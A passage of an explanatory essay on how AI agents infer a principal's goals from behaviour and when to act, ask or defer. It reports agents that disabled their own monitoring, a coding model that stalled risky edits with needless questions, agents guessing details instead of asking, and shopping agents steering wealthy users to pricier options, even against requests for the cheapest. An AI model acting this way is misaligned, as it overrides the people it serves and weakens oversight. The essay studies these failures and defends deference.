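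A sensible account of a person needs more detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A planner that included this bias would have to specify how strong it is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the agent found the right planner and reward, it could reverse both by adding a few lines. The result would be about as simple and fit the behaviour just as well, so simplicity can't distinguish what the owner wants from its exact opposite.

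Other measures of simplicity do no better. The three pairs remain competitive when the measure includes the program's running time. Considering only the simplicity of the reward favours a reward of zero, and considering only the simplicity of the planner favours a fully rational planner, which implies that the person wanted to make every typing error.

The argument has gaps. Length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that basic steps, such as reversing a sign, are short in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible accounts are more complex. A critic could add that the shortest description of the owner's behaviour probably models what she wants, because her wants explain so much of what she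 does. That may well be true, but nothing in the description would identify which part of it is the goal.

An agent with no assumptions also can't limit the damage by being careful. Whatever plan it chooses, there is some possible reward under which that plan loses at least half as much as the worst plan could lose under any reward.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. They point out that people do it all the time and often reach the same conclusions, so people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An agent can get them from several sources.

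Some useful assumptions are very weak. If the agent assumes that the furniture maker wants something and usually acts in ways that serve it, it can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. If it also assumes that her goals concern things like profit, deliveries and free evenings rather than individual clicks, it need not conclude that she wanted her typing errors. If it assumes that people learn, and she accepted rush orders for two months and then stopped, it can treat her later behaviour as the better guide.

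Weak assumptions of this kind cannot settle close cases. The owner may have deleted the bench campaign because the workshop was full, or because an angry phone call made her panic. Both are human responses, and both serve a goal of hers. To tell them apart, the agent needs a detailed model of how often people panic and how they behave when they do. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) has the analyst explicitly specify a standard of ideal behaviour, then learn from the data how a person departs from it, for example by being overconfident or by updating her beliefs badly. The learned biases depend on that standard being right, because a person with a different goal would look biased.

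An agent could also draw on human psychology and judge the owner's behaviour as other people would, since people have long practice at judging each other. But their judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument. Even a person's view of her own values can shift with the order of the questions. Human judgement therefore gives an agent good answers only where people agree.

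The owner can also explain her behaviour in words. If the agent assumes that she mostly tells the truth, and she writes "we can't keep up", it no longer has to guess whether she is tired of benches. She can also say that an action was a mistake, which her actions alone can't show. Similarly, a daily smoker who says he wishes he could stop is telling an observer that he smokes against his own wishes, rather than because he wants to. Without the assumption of truthfulness, statements don't help in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, because a statement is another action, and an anti-rational owner would say the opposite of what she wanted. People can also be wrong about themselves. In the lottery experiment, participants' instructions predicted their choices slightly less well than their earlier choices did.

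Language models offer a fourth source, because they have learned from text in which people explain themselves and one another. Given the owner's deletion and her "please pause", a current model can suggest that she has run out of capacity, even if nobody listed that hypothesis in advance. This is a good practical answer to the theorem, but it does not refute it, because the model inherits its normative assumptions from people's judgements about goals and mistakes in the text. Some of those assumptions are conventional, which may be why the system built by Zhao and colleagues treated a man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research. The inherited assumptions will mostly be right for a principal with ordinary goals, and are least reliable for one who wants something unusual, such as a workshop that never grows.

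### How wrong the behaviour model can be

Some of the assumptions an agent makes about its owner will be wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the behaviour model leads to a small error in the inferred goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this question for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

An agent that assumes perfectly rational behaviour has no guarantee of inferring the right reward if that assumption is wrong. An agent that uses the Boltzmann model will still infer a reward that identifies the best actions, as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one, whatever the exact probabilities. To rank every possible course of action correctly, the agent needs the person's choices to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, though it can be wrong about the rationality parameter β.

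In these results, an inferred reward is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error as a distance between rewards, from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank every course of action in the same order, and a reward and its exact reverse are at distance 1. The table combines the two papers' results for the Boltzmann model.

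| What the agent gets wrong | What it can still rely on |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The ranking of every course of action |
| The formula, though the best action is still the most likely | The best actions, but not the ranking of the rest |
| How often she takes each action, by a tiny amount | Nothing: the error can be close to 1 |
| How much she discounts the future, by a tiny amount | Nothing: an error of 0.5 is possible |
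| What her actions lead to, by a tiny amount | Nothing: an error of 0.5 is possible |

Errors in the observed frequencies do the most harm when a person seems close to indifferent. Suppose the owner picks benches over tables 51% of the time. With β at 1, this implies that she values benches more by 0.04 points. If the agent's records happen to show 49%, the agent infers the reverse. It would need nearly 10,000 choices to estimate the frequency to within one percentage point. The mistake is harmless if she really doesn't care, but serious if she has strong preferences and chooses very erratically, which would produce the same frequencies.

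An agent that assumes the wrong discount rate will misjudge the owner's preferences when a decision involves large sums. Suppose she can pay £9,900 for timber this month and sell the finished furniture for £10,000 next month, and she is as likely to do so as not. If she values next month's money at 99% of this month's, the sale is worth exactly £9,900 to her now, so she is neutral about the work itself. An agent that assumed 98% would value the sale at £9,800 and conclude that she enjoys the work enough to make up the missing £100, while one that assumed 100% would conclude that she dislikes it by the same amount. Estimates of how people discount the future vary much more than these assumptions do.

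The last row of the table describes the furniture maker's agent. The agent believes that advertising a bench leads to a delivered bench and a happy customer, but in a busy week it leads to a late delivery and a refund. The agent is wrong about what her actions lead to because it can't see the constraint she works under. Under Skalse and Abate's theorem, there is then no assurance that the goal it infers will be anywhere near hers.

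These worst-case results cover every conceivable reward function, including some that no human has, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange rewards could remove some of the bad cases. An agent that already knew roughly what timber and labour were worth to the owner would have made only a small error about her enjoyment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behaviour models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Learning the planner from data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried it in 2019, in a separate step from learning the reward, and met significant practical difficulties.

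### False beliefs and inconsistent choices

The Boltzmann model allows for a lot of randomness in a person's choices, but it can fail when her mistakes follow a pattern, because her most likely action may then not be her best one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two such patterns, false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

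One way to represent inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. If k is 1, she would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because she values tomorrow's $110 at only $55. But if she were choosing today between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, she would wait for the $110, because she values it at about $3.44 and the $100 at about $3.23. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

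In their main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She had started out nearer to another branch of the shop, so if she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone there. If she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept walking. The model explains her route as that of someone who preferred the café when she set out and didn't foresee the temptation. It also infers that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by much, or she would have resisted. A person with the same tastes and more foresight would take a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

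Ignorance can explain the same journeys, since she may not have known that the nearer branch was open. Someone who takes the long way round to the café may have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model assigns each of these explanations a probability and infers her tastes, beliefs and discounting together.

Two of a person's three journeys end at the doughnut shop, and one ends at the café by the long route. From these journeys, a model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and that the café journey was a random error. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same journeys, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Other participants, who knew from earlier journeys that she liked the café, rated temptation as the best explanation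 for her going to the doughnut shop. Participants without that history more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer branch or preferred the further one.

The results show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They can't show that those inferences are correct, because the person in the example is fictional and human judgement was the only standard. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. Their model also makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that a person's preference is what she would value if delay made no difference. Under this assumption, the plan she made at the start of the walk, rather than the choice she made at the doughnut shop, reflects her preference.

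That assumption is easy to accept for doughnuts but harder for the workshop. Suppose the owner decides in January to cap spring orders at 35 so that she can see her children, then lifts the cap in May when a hotel asks for 20 tables. She may have given in to temptation, or she may have learned something since January. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that such inconsistency makes it harder to learn a principal's "true" objective, and suggests that an AI fiduciary could usefully act as an adviser and help the principal correct the inconsistency. An adviser can remind the owner of her January decision without having to judge which decision reflected her true preferences.

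### When no explanation fits

All these models assume that one of their hypotheses is true, and Bayes' rule alone can't reveal when none is. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues propose that a robot estimate both the person's goal and β from her behaviour. If her actions look nearly random even under the best hypothesis, the robot infers that its hypotheses may all be wrong and learns less from those actions.

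Suppose a competitor has threatened to sue the furniture maker over benches with curved backs. Of ten bench adverts, she deletes the five that show a curved back. An agent that has never considered the shape of the back sees her delete half the adverts for no apparent reason, so its best estimate of β is about zero. But she is normally careful, so the agent should suspect that it has missed something.

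The method has two limitations. First, a low β can also mean that the principal was in a hurry, although it is reasonable to learn less from her actions in that case too. Second, and more seriously, a wrong hypothesis can fit well. If the agent has seen only one deletion, in a busy week, a capacity limit explains it perfectly and the fit gives no sign of the threatened lawsuit. The test would also never flag the anti-rational pair, because that pair fits any behaviour perfectly.

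### What people choose and what is good for them

Even if an agent overcame all these problems and knew exactly what the owner was pursuing, it might still not know what she wants in the sense that matters for serving her. The dispute over this began among economists, before AI existed.

Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference in papers from 1938 onwards because he wanted a theory of consumers that didn't depend on unobservable feelings of satisfaction. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she reveals a preference for A over B. His weak axiom requires that she then never buy B when she can also afford A. An economist can check this against her receipts without asking her anything.

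Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that a sensible person can break such rules, because the menu can change what a choice means. Suppose a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather accept than go home. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she may well go home. Adding an option has reversed her choice between tea and home, which looks inconsistent, but her tastes haven't changed. She has learned something about her host from the offer. In the same way, the furniture maker might buy a promotion from one website, then refuse the same promotion from another that also sells fake reviews. An agent that took the refusal as a dislike of promotions would be wrong.

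A defender can reply that tea with a stranger and tea with a cocaine user are different options, which makes the choices consistent again. But if the observer may redescribe the options whenever choices seem to conflict, no choices ever conflict, and the axiom rules nothing out. The observer has to decide which differences matter to the person, and can't work that out from her choices alone.

Daniel Hausman makes a related point about beliefs in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Romeo could have run away with Juliet, and would have preferred that to death, but he kills himself because he believes she is dead. A choice therefore shows a preference only in combination with the person's beliefs about her options. Hausman takes a preference to be a comparison of alternatives that covers everything that matters to the person, so someone can prefer what is worse for her, as when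 she makes a sacrifice for a friend. In his view, preferences are good evidence about a person's welfare only when she is looking after her own interests, is well informed and judges well.

A good defence of revealed preference against these criticisms is that it was never meant as a theory of the mind. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2008) argues that economists use choices to predict other choices, and that facts about the brain neither support nor refute their models. Choices are also useful evidence in practice, because they have consequences for the person who makes them, while statements have few. Respecting choices also protects people from those who claim to know better, since an agent that may dismiss any of the owner's decisions as a mistake can justify doing anything in her name. For familiar, repeated decisions with quick results, such as which supplier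 to use, her choices are probably the best available guide to what she wants.

Behaviour is a much worse guide to a person's preferences when something tempts her. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but sees only what they do. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side may take over and keep her scrolling. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to continue.

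In a simplified version, the first post is worth 3 points to the user's considered side, and each later post subtracts 1 point because it wastes her time. After each post, impulse makes her continue with probability p, so she sees p ÷ (1 − p) further posts on average. At p = 0.5, that is one further post, and the average visit is worth 2 points. If the platform raises p to 0.8 by making its posts more compulsive, she sees four further posts, and the average visit is worth −1. The platform records the average visit growing from two posts to five, which looks like success. A user who anticipates this will delete the app as soon as p passes 0.75, after a long period in which her use only increased.

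Kleinberg and colleagues accept that engagement can be good for users. If the platform had raised the value of its posts instead, users would have stayed longer and been better off. An observer can't tell from the length of the visit which of the two happened. The furniture maker's agent could make the same mistake if it noticed that she opens the sales figures 15 times a night and began sending her hourly updates.

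The problem is worse when the agent can influence the person, because it can then cause the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from the sales that they really like the products. Their framework can describe this as the system leaving a person's reward unchanged but pushing her into a situation where she pursues it badly. It can equally describe her tastes as having changed, so the system again needs a normative assumption to tell manipulation from persuasion.

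### Aiming at something other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. A utility function implies an exchange rate between any two options, but people may have no such rate for some of the things they value. The furniture maker may have no figure for how much profit would make up for breaking her word to the local shop. Preferences also leave out reasons. She may refuse an advert because it is dull or because it is dishonest, and her low ranking of it doesn't show which.

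They propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should have a say in setting them. A good advertising manager doesn't lie to customers or sell what the firm can't deliver, whatever his employer clicks on. An agent that followed those standards would have less need to work out its owner's deepest wishes, and the owner's tired late-night choices would be less likely to mislead it.

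A defender of preferences can ask what gives the standards authority, if not what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people with very different values can still agree on how an assistant should behave, as they do for doctors and lawyers. People can agree more easily on general duties than on details such as the limit of 40 orders, so the furniture maker's agent would still have to use her behaviour to infer the facts she hasn't shared.

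## When to act on an inferred goal, when to ask and when to defer

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has correctly worked out that her workshop is full. It could pause her adverts, warn her customers about delays, or pay another workshop to build some of the benches. She might be glad of any of these, but the agent also has to know which it may do without asking.

### Wanting something and authorising it

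Even a very confident prediction that a principal wants something does not authorise an agent to do it. She has to have given permission, by words or conduct. The owner may want another workshop to build her benches but still want to choose it herself, since her name will be on them. When she handed over her advertising account, she let the agent start and stop adverts, but not sign contracts with other joiners, even if it is 99% sure that she would sign.

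Her behaviour can be evidence of what she permits as well as of what she wants. If the agent has changed the prices in her adverts every month for a year, and she has discussed the changes with it and never objected, it can reasonably carry on. But the agent needs separate evidence of what she permits, even when it knows what she wants. For example, her deletion of the bench campaign is good evidence about whether she wants bench adverts, but it doesn't show who may spend her money on joinery.

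*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, applies the same distinction to small tasks. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. This serves the inferred goal and leaves the decision to the user. Agents don't always respect the distinction. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents mistook routine instructions for permission.

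Acting on an inferred wish is usually safer when it means doing less than when it means doing more. If the agent wrongly concludes that the owner wants fewer adverts, she loses some orders and tells it to restore them. If it wrongly concludes that she wants a partner and acts on that, she may be bound by a contract. Askell and Carlsmith similarly say that when Claude can't tell whether a message really comes from the business that deployed it, it should be warier of a message that loosens its restrictions than of one that tightens them. Doing less can still do harm. Wrongly pausing her adverts in the weeks before Christmas could cost the owner much of the year's profit.

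### When a question is worth asking

For acts within its authority, the agent can weigh the risk of being wrong against the cost of a question. Let the loss from an act be the amount by which it leaves her worse off than the best act available. The agent doesn't know which explanation h of her behaviour is true, so it averages over them:

expected loss of act a = Σ P(h) × loss(a, h)

The agent's best guess is the act with the lowest expected loss. The agent should ask the principal first if that expected loss is greater than the loss from asking, assuming her answer would settle which act is best.

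"Please pause" doesn't specify which adverts to pause. After reading it, the agent assigned a probability of 0.88 to a capacity limit and 0.12 to the other explanations. Pausing every advert costs her nothing if she is at capacity. Otherwise, she loses £40 of profit before she notices and restarts them. Interrupting her with a question costs £10 of her time.

The agent is also considering an email to 3,000 past customers to warn them that deliveries now take ten weeks. If she is at capacity, the warning saves her £150 a day in refunds. If she isn't, it drives away £2,000 of business, and the agent can't unsend the email.

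| | Pause every advert | Email past customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Loss if wrong | £40 | £2,000 |
| Expected loss | £4.80 | £240 |
| Cost of a question | £10 | £10 |
| What the agent should do | Pause, and tell her | Ask first |

The agent is equally sure in both cases, but she can undo only the pause. To send the email without asking, the agent would have to be at least 99.5% sure that she was at capacity.

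Overconfidence also does less harm when an act is reversible. If the correct probability is 0.7 instead of 0.88, pausing without asking has an expected loss of £12, only £2 more than the cost of asking. Sending the email without asking has an expected loss of £600.

Asking costs more when the reply is slow. If the owner takes two days to answer and the agent sends nothing in the meantime, the expected cost in refunds is 0.88 × £300 = £264. The £10 for her time brings the total to £274, which is more than the £240 the agent risks by sending the email at once. Before sending the email, the agent should look for something reversible to do while it waits, such as putting a notice about delays on her website.

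One good answer can also settle many later decisions. If she replies that she can build 40 orders a week, the agent won't need to ask about the next ten campaigns, so the question may be worth asking even if the benefit to the first campaign alone wouldn't justify it. An agent in an assistance game would count this future benefit. A question is less useful when the principal is unlikely to know the answer. If she has never counted her weekly deliveries, the agent would do better to ask how many orders went out last week than how many she can manage.

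### Details that only the principal can supply

An agent can apply this rule only if it notices that it is guessing. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents notice this. It set 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, and gave each agent a log of 3,051 past actions by the phone's fictional owner. Each request left out some details. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from past bookings, but not the time or the party size. Human experts checked that the log clearly supported every detail the agent was meant to infer and contained none of those it was meant to ask about. The agent could message a simulated user at any point, and the user answered only the questions it was asked.

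The table gives the results as percentages. A task counts as a success only if the agent got everything right.

| Agent | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Ask-only details it asked about | Requests that were necessary | Tasks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 | 36.2 |
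| Kimi K3 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 | 26.2 |

The agents had little trouble operating the phone. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, but it often booked the wrong thing. Every agent did worse on the details it had to ask for, and asked about fewer than half of them. The agents probably got some of these details right by luck, since Kimi K3 got 39.3% of them right but asked about only 15.9%.

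Ning and colleagues read failed runs of two of the agents and found different kinds of failure. Sometimes an agent never noticed it had a choice to make. When asked to book a round trip with no dates, it kept the dates the app had filled in. At other times it noticed the missing information and guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then decided against it.

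Giving Qwen3.8-27B more of the user's history raised its score on inferable details but barely changed its score on ask-only details. The score on inferable details rose from 35% to 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and adding more events made little difference. The model also asked fewer questions, and the share of ask-only details it asked about fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it. A long record of the furniture maker's behaviour could likewise make her agent less likely to ask about a limit that the record doesn't contain.

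Instructing agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting worked much better. Claude Sonnet 5's score on ask-only details rose from 41.5% to 82.0%, and its task success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But only 42.5% of its requests were necessary, down from 60.4%. Pushing agents to ask more may make them ask too much. This happened to Cursor by accident when its coding model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

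Newer models may well do better, and a simulated user never gets annoyed. Every missing detail in the benchmark is also either clear from the log or absent from it, unlike in most working relationships. The furniture maker's capacity is in between, because her deletion and her "please pause" make a limit likely but don't show what it is. More encouragingly, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable. An agent might also ask more questions when an owner deletes her best campaign, if it recognises the deletion as an obstacle.

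### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Asking for approval isn't always the cautious choice, because the principal may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code, wait for her approval or drop the task. She and the assistant receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the code never runs.

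| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because nothing happens | +5, because it runs faster |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval, and the person doesn't know which code she is approving. On version 1.0, the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the average of −1 and +5 is +2, so she approves. Over the four equally likely cases, the pair earns an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

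They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code then earns +3 or −1. Modern code earns +5 on version 2.0 and nothing on version 1.0, where she still refuses. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. The gain comes from the case where she would have refused working code.

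A one-word message from either side would raise the payoff further. If the assistant told her which code it had, she could approve exactly the two cases that work, and the pair would earn (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. By the rule above, the message is worth sending if doing so lowers the payoff by less than 1/4.

This illustrates a general result from Garber and colleagues, who prove that if one side's information adds nothing to what the other side knows, the pair loses nothing by letting the better-informed side decide. The assistant can therefore always wait for a better-informed person, and never needs to wait if it is better informed itself. Neither side has to know everything about the situation. The same holds if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, since the listener then becomes the better-informed side.

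In the workshop, the owner knows about her joiners and the agent knows which adverts bring in orders, so neither is better informed in this sense. She could make every decision herself if the agent told her all it knew, but she hired it so that she wouldn't have to. Telling the agent about her limits would take her far less time.

When only some information is shared, a designer can't assume that an agent will defer more to a better-informed principal. In a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, the person at first knows only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, and the best assistant waits for approval whatever type of code it has. If she learns the full version number, the best assistant runs one type of code without waiting, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

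These results depend on strong assumptions. The person and the assistant want exactly the same thing, and she makes no mistakes. They meet for only one decision, so neither learns from the other over time. Both understand the game, and giving approval takes her no time or effort. The assumption of shared goals matters most, because it means the assistant has no faults that the person might need to correct. The furniture maker's agent can't be sure that this assumption holds in its own case.

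### Deferring even when it costs something

In the file-deletion game, the pair scores 3/4 of a point less per decision when the assistant always waits than when it acts alone. That loss may be acceptable if there is some chance that the assistant's goals or beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose the chance is 1%. Acting alone gains 0.75 points in the other 99% of cases, so on average it is better than always waiting only if a faulty assistant would do less than about 74 points of damage per decision. An assistant with access to a company's whole file system could easily do more damage than that.

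The assistant can't settle this by checking how confident it is, because a faulty assistant could be just as confident. Askell and Carlsmith argue that because training is imperfect, a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. They therefore ask it not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is sure of its reasoning. Claude may still object and may decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not resist when the right people tell it to stop.

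A critic might reply that caution can also do harm. Askell and Carlsmith agree that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and they list unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the faults they want Claude to avoid. An agent that waited for the owner to approve every advert would save them no work.

The two positions are easier to reconcile in practice than in the game, where acting without waiting also means disabling the off switch. An advertising agent can run a routine advert without approval and still let the owner stop it a minute later. Always accepting a stop, even when the agent believes she has misunderstood the figures, sacrifices very little compared with always waiting for permission. The agent should therefore accept every stop but wait for permission only before acts she can't undo.

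Stopping can occasionally do damage, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving her orders from one system to another. The agent should then warn her about the half-moved orders, but still stop if she insists.

### Instructions that come without reasons

An agent can follow an instruction without knowing why its principal gave it. Askell and Carlsmith imagine an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather with its customers. The instruction looks odd and might seem to withhold useful information, but a new employee would guess that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow it. Claude should do the same whenever a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason, even if Claude can't think of one. Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do.

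The instruction "Please pause" easily passes this test. The agent should pause whether the owner is at capacity, tired of benches or worried about a lawsuit, and it needs to infer her reason only to decide what to do afterwards. An instruction to promise delivery within a week would fail the test if the workshop were ten weeks behind, because customers who relied on the promise would lose money.

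Askell and Carlsmith also warn against too much inference. They say Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and should not assume too much about what someone "really" wants. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask. Anthropic's best model in the iPrefBench test asked about fewer than half of the details it couldn't have known, which suggests that Anthropic's models don't yet ask often enough.

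OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) takes a similar position. It says models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. They should also limit the harm from honest mistakes by controlling side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty. The August 2026 revision, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "Increase sales" relies on such a premise because it assumes the workshop can make more furniture. An agent that suspects otherwise can follow the instruction for now and tell her about its doubt.

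### Secrets the agent has worked out

Suppose the owner is hiding a constraint because she is negotiating to sell her business. She has told nobody, but she has stopped booking adverts beyond June and has asked for three years of sales figures in a single file. A capable agent may well guess that she plans to sell.

Asking about an inferred goal can itself do harm. If an outside agency can read the agent's messages, "Are you selling the business?" might reach the owner's staff or a competitor. If there is a 5% chance of a leak that would take £20,000 off the price, the question has an expected cost of £1,000, and it also takes up her time. The agent can instead ask whether it should plan any advertising after June. She can answer that without revealing anything, and the agent learns all it needs for its work.

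The agent should also avoid leaving its guess where others might find it, such as in a shared planning note. Its actions can also reveal the guess. If it suddenly cancels every booking after June, the agency may infer from this what the agent inferred from the owner's behaviour. If one of the joiners asks whether the business is for sale, the agent can say that it doesn't discuss the owner's affairs. That answer works best if the agent has always given it, even when there was nothing to hide. The agent should not say that the business isn't for sale. Under Askell and Carlsmith's standard of honesty, Claude may keep things to itself but should basically never lie.

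However, an agent shouldn't hide its guesses from the owner herself. If she asks why it stopped planning for the summer, it should give her the real reason, so that she can correct it if she only wanted a holiday.

### Inferences that work against the principal

An agent that understands its principal well can also use that knowledge against her interests, even if nobody designed it to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI shopping agents steer richer people towards more expensive options. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models, which recommended flights, health insurance or computer science PhD programmes from fixed lists of 200 options.

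The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of two values each for finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", without mentioning money. Depending on the trial, the agents could look up the user's profile or read the user's emails. Since the options and prices never changed, differences in results between users had to come from what the agents learned about them.

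Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where their results were reliable. With full access to the user's profile, the price gap between wealthier and poorer users was $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance with Claude Opus 4.8, and $92 and $122 with GPT-5.5. Compared with recommendations made without any personal information, flights were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor users. Insurance was $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14 cheaper for poor users, so most of the change came from recommending more expensive options to people who could afford them.

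These gaps don't prove disloyalty, because wealthy people may prefer direct flights and better cover, and a good human assistant might also book them more comfortable seats. In other trials, though, when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available. This is much stronger evidence of an agent overriding its principal, but it depends heavily on one old model. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

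Hiding the profile only partly helped, because the agents could work out a user's wealth from emails about other things. When agents had the whole inbox instead, the gap for flights was on average about a third as large as with the profile. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 with the full inbox but $248 when it could open only two emails. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents limited to a few emails choose the financial ones and see little else to balance them.

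For capable models, blocking the financial part of the profile removed most of the gap, but blocking other parts did not and sometimes widened it. When Claude Opus 4.8 had no access to users' jobs, its insurance gap grew from $284 to $317 a month.

The invented users were either clearly rich or poor, which may have made their wealth easier to spot than in real life, and each made only one request. The study also didn't measure whether more expensive recommendations left anyone worse off. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that using an email about someone's pension to choose her flight is wrong even if she ends up happier, because she shared the email for another purpose.

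The furniture maker faces the same risk whenever her agent can see more than its task requires. It might learn from her bank statements that she had a good year and start buying more expensive advertising slots. Or it might notice that she approves almost anything after eleven at night and start sending its requests then. Both inferences could be accurate, but she would object to both if she knew. She can limit which records the agent uses for each task. She can also state her limits as numbers. "Spend at most £50 a day" would leave the agent less room than "keep it cheap" to decide what she can afford. In the flight trials, a stated maximum price brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.
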